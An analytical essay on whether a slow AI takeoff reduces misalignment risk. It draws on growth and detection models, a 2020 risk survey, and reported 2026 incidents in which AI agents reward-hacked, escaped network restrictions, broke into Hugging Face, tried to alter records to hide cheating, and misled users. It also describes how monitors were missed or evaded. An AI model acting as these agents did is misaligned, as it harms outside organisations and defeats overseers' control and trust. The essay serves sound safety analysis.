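A longer takeoff also gives a less careful competitor abroad more time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a second country that is six months behind the leader and builds up safety knowledge half as fast. The second country gets about four fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it catches up in 12 months if the leader stops. In the model, some rules that make the leader's own companies safer, including a limit on their monthly hazard, raise the risk for the world because they slow the leader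 late in the takeoff, when the second country can catch up with AI that is already very capable.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If both pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, it falls to 7 percent, provided that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff. If the second country's takeoff continues to completion, the chance is 79 percent even with the pause. The value of the pause therefore depends on whether the first country to finish could protect everyone from the second, for example with a defensive intervention. Gan assumes this protection rather than deriving it.

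Pauses also get harder to maintain over time because computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly broke a pause agreement could catch up in 12 months at the start, but in 5.7 months after two years. In an example with invented payoffs, the two countries would have reason to keep to a voluntary agreement for about 19 months.

### A growth model in which faster is safer

Gan's takeoff lasts a few years at most, whereas *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models technology as a whole over an unlimited future. Its results are about total existential risk, meaning any catastrophe that would kill everyone or permanently ruin human welfare, of which misaligned AI is one part.

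In the simplest version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Some discoveries raise it, such as nuclear weapons, and others lower it, such as vaccines. If $\delta(A)$ is the hazard at a given level and $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress there, the cumulative risk is

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

and the chance that humanity survives forever is $e^{-X}$. Moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk from that stretch. Faster progress can raise the hazard in the near term, because dangerous technology arrives sooner, but it can't raise the total. Stopping is the worst choice of all, since a constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

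The apparent conflict with Gan's baseline comes from a single assumption about whether people learn while capability stands still. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest version, they don't, because protection is itself a technology that arrives with progress. In Gan's model, they learn every month regardless. If safety research can only be done on stronger AI, the growth model is closer to the truth, and a slow takeoff mostly prolongs the danger. If people can learn a lot from existing systems, Gan's is closer.

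Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this themselves with a case in which safety policy follows a fixed calendar. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time as policy improves, here $1/(1+t)^2$. If technology grows like the square root of $1+t$, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because policy doesn't speed up to match the faster progress.

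They think policy would speed up if governments chose it well. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more of their income to lower the risk. Faster expected growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives them another reason to protect it. Under such a policy, faster progress tends to lower the cumulative risk or leave it unchanged, even if the government cares little about the distant future. But this assumes one government that weighs the whole danger, whereas Gan's racing companies each weigh a third of it. A takeoff of a year or two may also be too short for any government to adjust.

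The result also depends on the risk being state risk. For step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, they make the hazard proportional to $\dot{A}^\zeta$. With $\zeta = 1$, speed has no direct effect on the total hazard, just as in Gan's model. With $\zeta = 2$, doubling the speed doubles the total, because developing several dangerous things at once is worse than developing them one after another. With $\zeta = 0.5$, doubling the speed cuts the total by about 30 percent. The value of $\zeta$ therefore matters if the main worry is training a system that is suddenly too powerful. If the main worry is misaligned systems already in use, what matters is how many months they will be running.

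## Whether early failures are noticed, fixed and learned from

Gan's model takes the rate at which people learn as an input, and Shah's optimism depends on that rate being high. Serious failures at AI companies in 2026 give some evidence about that rate and bear on all four steps that Shah's argument needs: the flaw appears early in a form that people survive, someone notices it, the fix removes the cause, and the fix still works in stronger systems. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of going right, all four would go right about 41 percent of the time. But a flaw that isn't fixed can show up again, so developers get more than one attempt while AI is still weak.

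### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to training runs two months earlier. A longer technical report from OpenAI begins with 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files from the internet. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on that server asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and left their own. By 26 May some of these agents had reached the internet.

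This is the sort of early, harmless failure that Shah expects. The underlying problem is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and researchers have known about it for at least a decade. OpenAI's best-known example is an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The agents in 2026 were also trying to score well without doing the task, by looking for the answers online. Training had encouraged this. One agent broke into the place where a hidden program was stored, copied the program into its answer and received a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely.

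Some failures appear only when models gain a new ability. OpenAI describes a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around it. Someone who had tested only the earlier models would have seen no sign of the problem, so any warning came at most one generation ahead.

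The damage in July was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected and calls the episode a "warning shot".

It is less clear what the warning was about. OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. None of this requires a hidden long-term aim. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that developers train models on tasks lasting a week at most, so he would expect the models to learn to seek short-term reward, not to plan for power. If he is right, today's training should produce open failures, and we can't infer from them that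 a system with long-term aims would reveal those aims early.

The agents tried to tamper with their records so that the test wouldn't count their answers as cheating, and these attempts do support the idea that early concealment is clumsy. According to OpenAI, the agents were highly explicit about this in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. Anyone reading it could have seen what they were doing.

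### Eight weeks from seeing to understanding

Nobody at OpenAI who saw these signs acted on their full meaning until late July.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a test; on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
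| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7–8 July | Found a new route to the internet and rebuilt the message board | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |
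| 23–25 July | | Shut down the family of models responsible and stopped its training |

About 55 days passed between 26 May and 20 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. By then the restarted tests had been running for more than a week.

People noticed the individual events quickly, and in June the responders even identified the message board. But the leaders who handled the server failure in July didn't understand that agents were working together, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. Failing to act is more worrying for the feedback argument, because better detection doesn't fix it.

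OpenAI had monitors, other AI models that read an agent's chain of thought and flag suspicious plans, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the test, and nobody did on 27 June.

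The new rules address that decision. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, can use tools in training or testing. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November OpenAI also had a central system for stopping jobs, which takes at most 35 seconds once a person decides to intervene or a monitor triggers a stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

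Other organisations differ widely in how fast they respond. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected an OpenAI model using real outside accounts during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

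Outsiders have had little chance to check how the warnings got lost. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the break-in, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes late May and 27 June, when people at OpenAI saw the problem and carried on.

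### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested can mislead even an attentive developer. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

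We can't tell how much of the fall in covert behaviour from 13 to 0.4 percent would carry over to a situation the model took to be real. The models' chains of thought often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. The problem affects both noticing and fixing flaws, because a developer who finds a flaw through tests usually uses similar tests to check that it has gone.

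Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well, however. In July OpenAI's agents knew they were in a test and reasoned at length about how the grading worked. Many had obtained the right answer days earlier by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face, partly because they believed the grader would reject the answer unless they had also found it in the intended way. The grader made no such check, so the extra effort couldn't have raised their scores. Awareness of the test made their behaviour worse, in a way that was easy to see afterwards.

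Reading a model's reasoning is currently the best way to find out what it thinks is going on, but this may stop working. Shah told Wiblin that many people expect such monitoring to break down within a year or two, while his own median estimate is four to five years. Even on his estimate, a ten-year takeoff would outlast the method, so a longer takeoff could include more years in which developers see less of what their models are thinking. METR and Redwood have also found weaknesses in the monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of view. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

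### Closing a gap or removing a habit

The repairs of 5 and 6 July worked for about two days. OpenAI removed the credentials that agents had been sharing and blocked the routes they had used, and this also happened to wipe the message board. Some of the agents that rebuilt it on 8 July had gone through training while the first board existed. They had probably learned that other agents could help them and that restrictions were obstacles, and changes to the server could not undo that.

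After July, OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems. It changed the grading in training so that a model can earn reward for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It also built training exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when they find a useful password or another agent tries to persuade them otherwise.

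One of OpenAI's measurements shows how easily a fix to a model's surroundings can be mistaken for a fix to the model. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell by as much as a hundredfold. This protects users, but the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, were the same in both conditions. The original tendency returns when anyone runs the model without those surroundings, as OpenAI did in July to measure its full abilities.

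The long-running model that kept working against its restrictions is a better example of learning, because OpenAI found a specific cause inside the model and worked on it. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found the model remembered its instructions less reliably in long sessions, changed its training to address this, and built new tests from failures it had seen in use. The model's alignment improved on extended tasks. OpenAI also says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still slip through as training tasks become more complex.

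Another escape happened on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced improved controls on 18 August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that an agent in training, working on an information-search task without internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months.

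People could cite this incident for either side. Both this agent and the one on 8 May had a task that was easier with the internet, and both looked for a way out. Kahn concludes that the steps OpenAI took after July were insufficient, which is clearly true of the network controls. Whether the new alignment training failed is less clear, because OpenAI called the system a research model and it may have had little of that training. But OpenAI says its monitor caught the escape, whereas in July a security alert came only after the damage. The company also stopped work within days.

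OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, this time with no internet access. This is a small example of AI speeding up the correction of AI, which would also help in a fast takeoff. But the agents were looking for software flaws, which a successful break-out proves exist, and no comparable test proves that a model has a bad goal.

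There may have been other escapes. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented on this. After the September pause, the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

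### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time, in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At the end of September it cancelled the October release. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

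Safety improvements in one model may not last in the next. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-6.1 Astra, some of the measures got worse again. The new model tried to use tools or services without permission and was more inclined to mislead people about what it had done.

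OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. The company expected a major improvement in work without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). But this quality is close to the persistence that OpenAI had named in August as a cause of the July break-in. The fix therefore conflicted with a feature that customers want, and in this version OpenAI seems to have kept the feature at the expense of the fix. Developers who want agents that can work alone for weeks will face the same conflict in every generation.

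OpenAI caught the problem and withheld the model one day before its annual developer conference, where many people expected major announcements. This is evidence for Shah's prediction that companies would accept some losses to avoid releasing dangerous systems. But the model was only slightly dangerous compared with the systems that worry Carlsmith, and OpenAI was under investigation at the time, so withholding it may have been easier than it would be in a close race.

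Even the claim that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both in simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that an early version of Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Completing an attack takes both inclination and skill. If Sol started such attacks just as often but usually failed, Astra would be more capable but no more misaligned. It would still pose a greater misalignment risk, because it would be more dangerous.

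Shah expects this sort of unevenness. He told Wiblin that developers can predict a new model's abilities fairly well from the computing power and labour they put in, but that its inclination to misbehave could change a lot between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. The argument that each system will resemble the last safe one depends on small steps in both ability and behaviour, but a gradual takeoff guarantees them only in ability.

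Researchers also change their minds about what a good fix is. Shah recalls that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding AI alignment research to models' training data so that models could help with such research. Most now prefer to filter it out, because a model might pick up the role of a malicious AI from those texts or learn in detail about the safeguards meant to contain it. Both objections get stronger as models get more capable, so a measure that made sense for weaker models became a liability.

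### A model of detection and repair

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a mathematical model that combines leaks, detection and repair. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two kinds. Cooperative labour tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee. Each kind also tends to produce more of itself. Uncooperative labour starts at 5 percent of the total.

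Well-behaved AI systems and careful engineers still produce some uncooperative systems by mistake, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers catch and correct part of the problem. The part they have dealt with is

$$O_{\text{fix}} = \frac{s}{b+s+e}$$

where $s$ is the stock of problems that developers have found and fixed, $b$ is the stock they have found but not yet fixed, and $e$ is the stock that escapes them. The last of these grows for two reasons. Uncooperative AI works on avoiding detection, and even without any such effort there is more to watch as AI does more work. Uncooperative labour then makes up this much of each new generation, before dividing by total production:

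$$F_u = (1 - O_{\text{fix}})(L + kq)$$

Here $L$ is leakage, $q$ is the current uncooperative share, and $k$ is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. EleutherAI sets $k$ to 1 because it sees no clear reason to expect either kind to reproduce itself better. Repair applies to both new leaks and existing uncooperative labour.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share of uncooperative systems settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Getting just below 10 percent would require half as much leakage, uncooperative systems that reproduce about 30 percent less well, or detection and repair that work three to six times as well as assumed. EleutherAI concludes that developers are investing far too little in safety.

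In this model, people lose control gradually. The share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after AI starts to contribute as much to AI development as people do, and it passes 20 percent more than five years after that point. The share rises faster under other plausible settings. Among the simulated futures that end above 20 percent, a quarter pass that level within about five months of the same point. People never hand over control at a single moment, so there is no obvious time to stop and check, as there was before the first atomic bomb test.

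The misbehaviour rate developers measure is the uncooperative share of AI labour multiplied by the fraction of it they can observe. If 8 percent of AI labour is uncooperative and developers see 60 percent of that, they measure a rate of 4.8 percent. They measure the same rate if 15 percent is uncooperative and they see 32 percent of it, although this second case is on the wrong side of EleutherAI's threshold.

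In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but it often differs little between good and bad futures. Every good future has a bad one that looks almost the same, but many bad futures look worse than any good one. A bad record is therefore strong evidence of trouble, while a clean record is only weak evidence of safety. By that standard, the 2026 incidents should worry us more than an uneventful year would have reassured us.

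The model has large gaps, and EleutherAI lists many of them. Its starting figures treat all the misbehaviour that AI companies measure today as self-reproducing, which it isn't. If only a small part ever becomes so, the uncooperative share stays small. But if some uncooperative systems are much better than others at passing on their traits, they could come to dominate, and the risk is higher. The message board may be a small example of this inheritance, since the agents that rebuilt it came out of training in which a board already existed. Several important values rest on weak evidence. The model also assumes that companies don't spend more on safety in response to high levels of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's two pauses were that kind of response.

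### Correction time against the pace of progress

In EleutherAI's model, takeoff speed has no effect on who ends up in control. Every rate in the model depends on how much AI labour has grown, not on how much time has passed, so a faster takeoff compresses the same path into less time. This would be good support for the share-only position if finding and fixing problems sped up exactly as much as everything else.

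We can see what happens if it doesn't. EleutherAI's central estimates imply that developers take nearly six months on average to fix a problem they know about, while AI labour doubles about every five months. Now suppose that fixing always takes that long, because people have to read the evidence, argue about it and approve a change. If developers can see half of all problems, and repair turns uncooperative labour into cooperative labour without waste, the long-run uncooperative share satisfies

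$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \ell\,\frac{1-O_{\text{fix}}}{O_{\text{fix}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the fraction of cooperative labour that leaks. A value of 13 percent for $\ell$ reproduces EleutherAI's 25 percent. The rest of the table follows from changing only the speed of growth.

| AI labour doubles every | Known problems that are fixed | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 72% | 19% |
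| 5 months | 56% | 25% |
| 2.5 months | 39% | 35% |
| 5 weeks | 24% | 49% |

These figures are rough, and EleutherAI warns that its model is unreliable when the uncooperative share is high. They do show that a slower pace helps to the extent that some part of correction happens at human speed. But halving the pace lowers the share only from 25 to 19 percent, still well above EleutherAI's threshold.

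In 2026 nearly all of the delay came from the pace at which people worked. OpenAI can now stop a job in 35 seconds, and the AI Security Institute needed an hour to contain a problem it had detected, but people at OpenAI took about 55 days after seeing disallowed internet access to stop it for good in that family of models. That is more than a third of a five-month doubling, and would have been about one and a half doublings if AI labour had been doubling every five weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out about six weeks after the July containment, so OpenAI had less time to learn from the incident before its next major release than it had taken to recognise it.

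Containing a failure is also quicker than removing its cause. OpenAI had identified persistence as a cause by 26 August, and a month later a model built to be more persistent was overstepping its permissions. We don't yet know how long it takes to remove a cause, because it isn't clear that anyone has done so.

### What would settle each step

Researchers can check whether failures appear early by testing old models with new tools. EleutherAI recommends that companies keep their old models and testing methods for this purpose. If each new method keeps finding serious failures that earlier tests missed, developers have been seeing only part of the problem. EleutherAI finds signs of this in the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. If new methods stop finding much, the early failures were probably visible all along. A model that was very good at hiding its failures could produce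 the same result, so the test is more convincing if evidence from inside the network agrees with it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is due to examine OpenAI's models during training.

It is easier to measure whether people notice failures. Someone can plant known failures in a company's systems and count how many the monitors flag, how many alerts staff dismiss, and how long staff take to act. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI in November to work as outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The evaluators would learn most if they could also see the alerts that nobody followed up, like the one on 27 June. They also need the full list of incidents.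 The state of California counts 80 in a lawsuit, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

A fix that reaches the cause of a failure should still work when the model runs on its own. OpenAI already has a test for how often a model tries to break into infrastructure. It could run that test in a sealed copy of its systems, without ChatGPT's instructions or filters, on kinds of impossible task that were not in the model's training, and publish the rate before and after the fix. If the rate fell only on familiar tasks, or only when the model mentioned being tested, the training would have taught the model what developers look for.

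It will take several generations of models to establish whether fixes hold in stronger systems. The same tests would have to be run on each new model, with attempts counted separately from successes, so that greater skill isn't mistaken for worse intentions or the reverse. Shah's position would be much stronger if several generations after GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and still stayed within their permissions. If each gain in persistence brings the overstepping back and developers have to suppress it again, extra years of takeoff will give them more practice at suppressing it but little reason to trust a system they can no longer stop.

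## How arguments pass from one claim to the other

Hardly anyone argues openly that misalignment must be less likely because its share of AI risk has fallen. The mistake usually happens when someone retells a result without its condition, or uses a word such as "safer" to cover every AI danger in one sentence and only misalignment in the next. For example, a blog post about one survey left out a condition that the survey stated clearly.

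### The 2020 survey

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give probabilities for five scenarios and an "other" option.

Three of the five scenarios are forms of misalignment. In "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, so humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two are a war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse.

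The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". These medians come from separate questions, so they don't have to add up to 100. Opinions varied widely, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70 percent or more. Respondents also rated their confidence from 0 (random answers) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die), and the median was 2.

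All of these probabilities are shares of the total risk, so we need each respondent's estimate of that total to turn them into risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, reports that the median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10 percent and individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. If the two people at these extremes both put half of the risk on misalignment, they would have given the same answer to the scenario question, even though their estimates of the chance of a misalignment catastrophe were 0.05 percent and 50 percent.

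The survey also found that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may find a fast takeoff as plausible as before and simply think other scenarios are now more likely to happen first. The lower estimates may therefore not be the good news about misalignment that they appear to be, particularly to someone who thinks the field has moved towards expecting a slow takeoff.

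A respondent might once have put total risk at 10 percent, with half of it from "Superintelligence", and might now put it at 25 percent, with a fifth from "Superintelligence". The scenario's share would have dropped from 50 to 20 percent, but its probability would still be 5 percent. Respondents could also have moved probability to the other two misalignment scenarios, which don't need a single system to leap ahead. In that case, even misalignment's share of total risk might not have fallen.

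It was unclear what counted toward the total risk. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined an AI catastrophe as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. Respondents who read the definition broadly were dividing up a larger total, so two people with identical beliefs could have reported different shares for misalignment.

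### How readers used it

Astral Codex Ten reports that all the scenarios "got about equal probabilities", apart from a higher figure for "other", but doesn't mention that these probabilities assume a catastrophe. Without that condition they look like forecasts, and they conflict because each scenario has a median of at least 10 percent while the median for all AI catastrophes together is also about 10 percent.

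The more important change is in the post's takeaways. The 10 percent figure was for any AI-related catastrophe, including war, misuse and events that humanity would survive. The takeaways apply the same figure to a narrower outcome. According to them, people in the field "mostly assign “low” probability (~10%) that unaligned AI will result in human extinction".

The median respondent put a combined 50 percent on the three misalignment scenarios. Half of 10 percent is 5 percent, and any cases of misaligned AI counted under "other" would add to that. This estimate is rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products, but the post probably made misalignment look up to twice as likely as the respondents thought. So the mistake can also make misalignment look more dangerous.

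The Alignment Newsletter's summary keeps the condition in a few words, describing the survey as "conditioning on an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and then asking which scenario happened".

The survey was meant partly to help set priorities for research on risk scenarios. Clarke and colleagues concluded that scenarios other than "Superintelligence" deserved closer study, since respondents found them about as likely and researchers had studied them far less. Shares are enough for this purpose because they are all fractions of the same total.

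In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riché, used the shares to compare fields of research. He matched each scenario with a field that might prevent it and wrote that "Taken at face value, working on improving Cooperation would only be x2 less impactful" than hard alignment work, counting only the importance of the problem. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misalignment less likely. Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across fields, not to discard the survey, and that the misalignment scenarios didn't overlap much with war and misuse.

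Riché has a point about importance, because for any one person the ratio of two risks' shares equals the ratio of their probabilities. If misalignment has twice the share of war, it is also twice as likely. The ratio doesn't show whether either risk would rise or fall in a slower takeoff, or how much a field can do about its risk. The authors said on LessWrong that they hadn't asked how much a field can do.

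### What "safer" covers

People who say a slow takeoff is safer usually mean that it lowers total risk. Altman's essay for OpenAI, for instance, mentions time for the public to adapt and for governments to regulate, which could help with misuse and economic upheaval as well as misalignment. Someone who mainly worries about misalignment may conclude that misalignment is less likely, but total risk can fall while misalignment risk rises.

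Suppose a fast takeoff carries a 10 percent risk from misalignment and a 15 percent risk from everything else. In a slow takeoff, defenders have time to prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks, so the other risks fall to 6 percent. But misaligned systems stay in use longer, so misalignment risk rises to 12 percent. Total risk is 18 percent instead of 25, so the slow takeoff is safer overall, even though misalignment is more likely.

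*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) contains many such arguments. The researchers used language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. For each conclusion, the models listed the premises that a guest had stated or seemed to take for granted, so quotations from the study here are in the models' words, not the guests'. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with summaries that models had also written.

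One guest, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, concludes that the risks from rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion are all "overstated and manageable through gradual, iterative development and countermeasures". Only his argument about rogue AI depends on gradual development. He expects systems as smart as a cat to come first, so that engineers can add safeguards step by step. On bioweapons, he argues that language models add little to what people can find in a library and that building a weapon takes practical expertise. On persuasion, he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks spam.

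If LeCun is right about bioweapons, they are a small danger at any speed of takeoff, but someone who quotes only his conclusion would credit gradual development with making them manageable. Someone else could accept the conclusion because his bioweapons argument convinced them, and feel reassured about rogue AI without having examined the claim that safeguards will keep up.

### Refuting the fast takeoff

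Many people first heard about AI risk through the story of a machine that becomes superintelligent overnight, so they may be too quick to conclude that the danger is small if that story is wrong.

Koçak and colleagues group the chains of reasoning on each side by mechanism. The most common optimistic mechanism about existential risk, which ten guests used, starts from the premise that AI progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to sudden human-level AI. The next step is that general intelligence may need major breakthroughs, and the conclusion is "Therefore, AI existential catastrophe is not imminent or credible."

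The premises give some support to "not imminent". They would support "not credible" only if a catastrophe required a sudden jump or the breakthroughs would never come, and the argument includes neither claim. A less common mechanism in the same catalogue also starts from gradual development but leads only to the conclusion its premises support, that "a sudden, uncontrolled superintelligence takeover is unlikely", which leaves slower disasters possible.

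One of LeCun's premises could fill the gap. He says that people who fear AI assume superintelligence will be a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. Many of them don't assume this. Researchers in the 2020 survey gave each of the five named scenarios an average probability between 15 and 18 percent, so "Superintelligence" received only about a third of the probability they gave to the three misalignment scenarios. The survey's descriptions of the other two misalignment scenarios don't mention a single system or a quick rise. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. Showing that a sudden takeover won't happen removes one route to a misalignment catastrophe, but the probability of the remaining routes has to be estimated separately.

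The study's comparison of LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, gave a similar result. The models found three independent disagreements: whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones, and whether the history of people inventing countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Even if Yampolskiy accepted LeCun's forecast of gradual progress, he could still think that a single failure would be fatal.

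The study can hide this kind of mistake. Koçak and colleagues assume that speakers intend to be coherent, and the models may supply missing steps. They say they don't judge whether the arguments are sound. About 76 percent of the conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise. If a guest jumped from "gradual" to "safe", the extracted chain might include a bridging premise that the guest had never considered. The study is good evidence that people make these arguments in public, but weaker evidence of how well any one person reasoned.

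### Dangers that come first

Misuse will probably cause serious harm before a takeover could, and some people conclude from this that misuse is the larger danger. Astral Codex Ten expressed surprise that war and misuse didn't rank above "Superintelligence" in the survey, "if only because" people could kill everyone with AI before the stranger scenarios could begin.

Because the survey asked which catastrophe had happened, this is a fair point about shares. The possibility of an earlier catastrophe makes later ones less likely, as with competing causes of death, but the size of the effect depends on how likely the earlier one is. Suppose that, over ten years, misuse has a hazard of 1 percent a year, while misalignment has none for the first five years and then 4 percent a year. If the first catastrophe prevents any other, misuse has about a 9 percent chance of causing it and misalignment about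 17 percent. Misalignment's chance would be 18 percent if misuse were impossible, so the possibility of misuse lowers it by only about one percentage point, even though the misuse risk starts five years earlier.

Four guests in the podcast catalogue give a cruder version of this argument. They describe the "real" risk as AI worsening existing social and economic problems, such as fraud, misinformation and inequality. They contrast these concrete, near-term harms with a catastrophe from AGI, which they regard as speculative or distant. That may be a good reason to deal with fraud now. But the contrast is about timing and certainty, not the amount of harm, and a distant catastrophe could still account for most of the expected deaths.

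The argument is stronger if early harms change what happens later, for instance if an attack leads governments to restrict AI research. But anyone who relies on this has to explain why such a response would happen and be strict enough.

### Probability and rank

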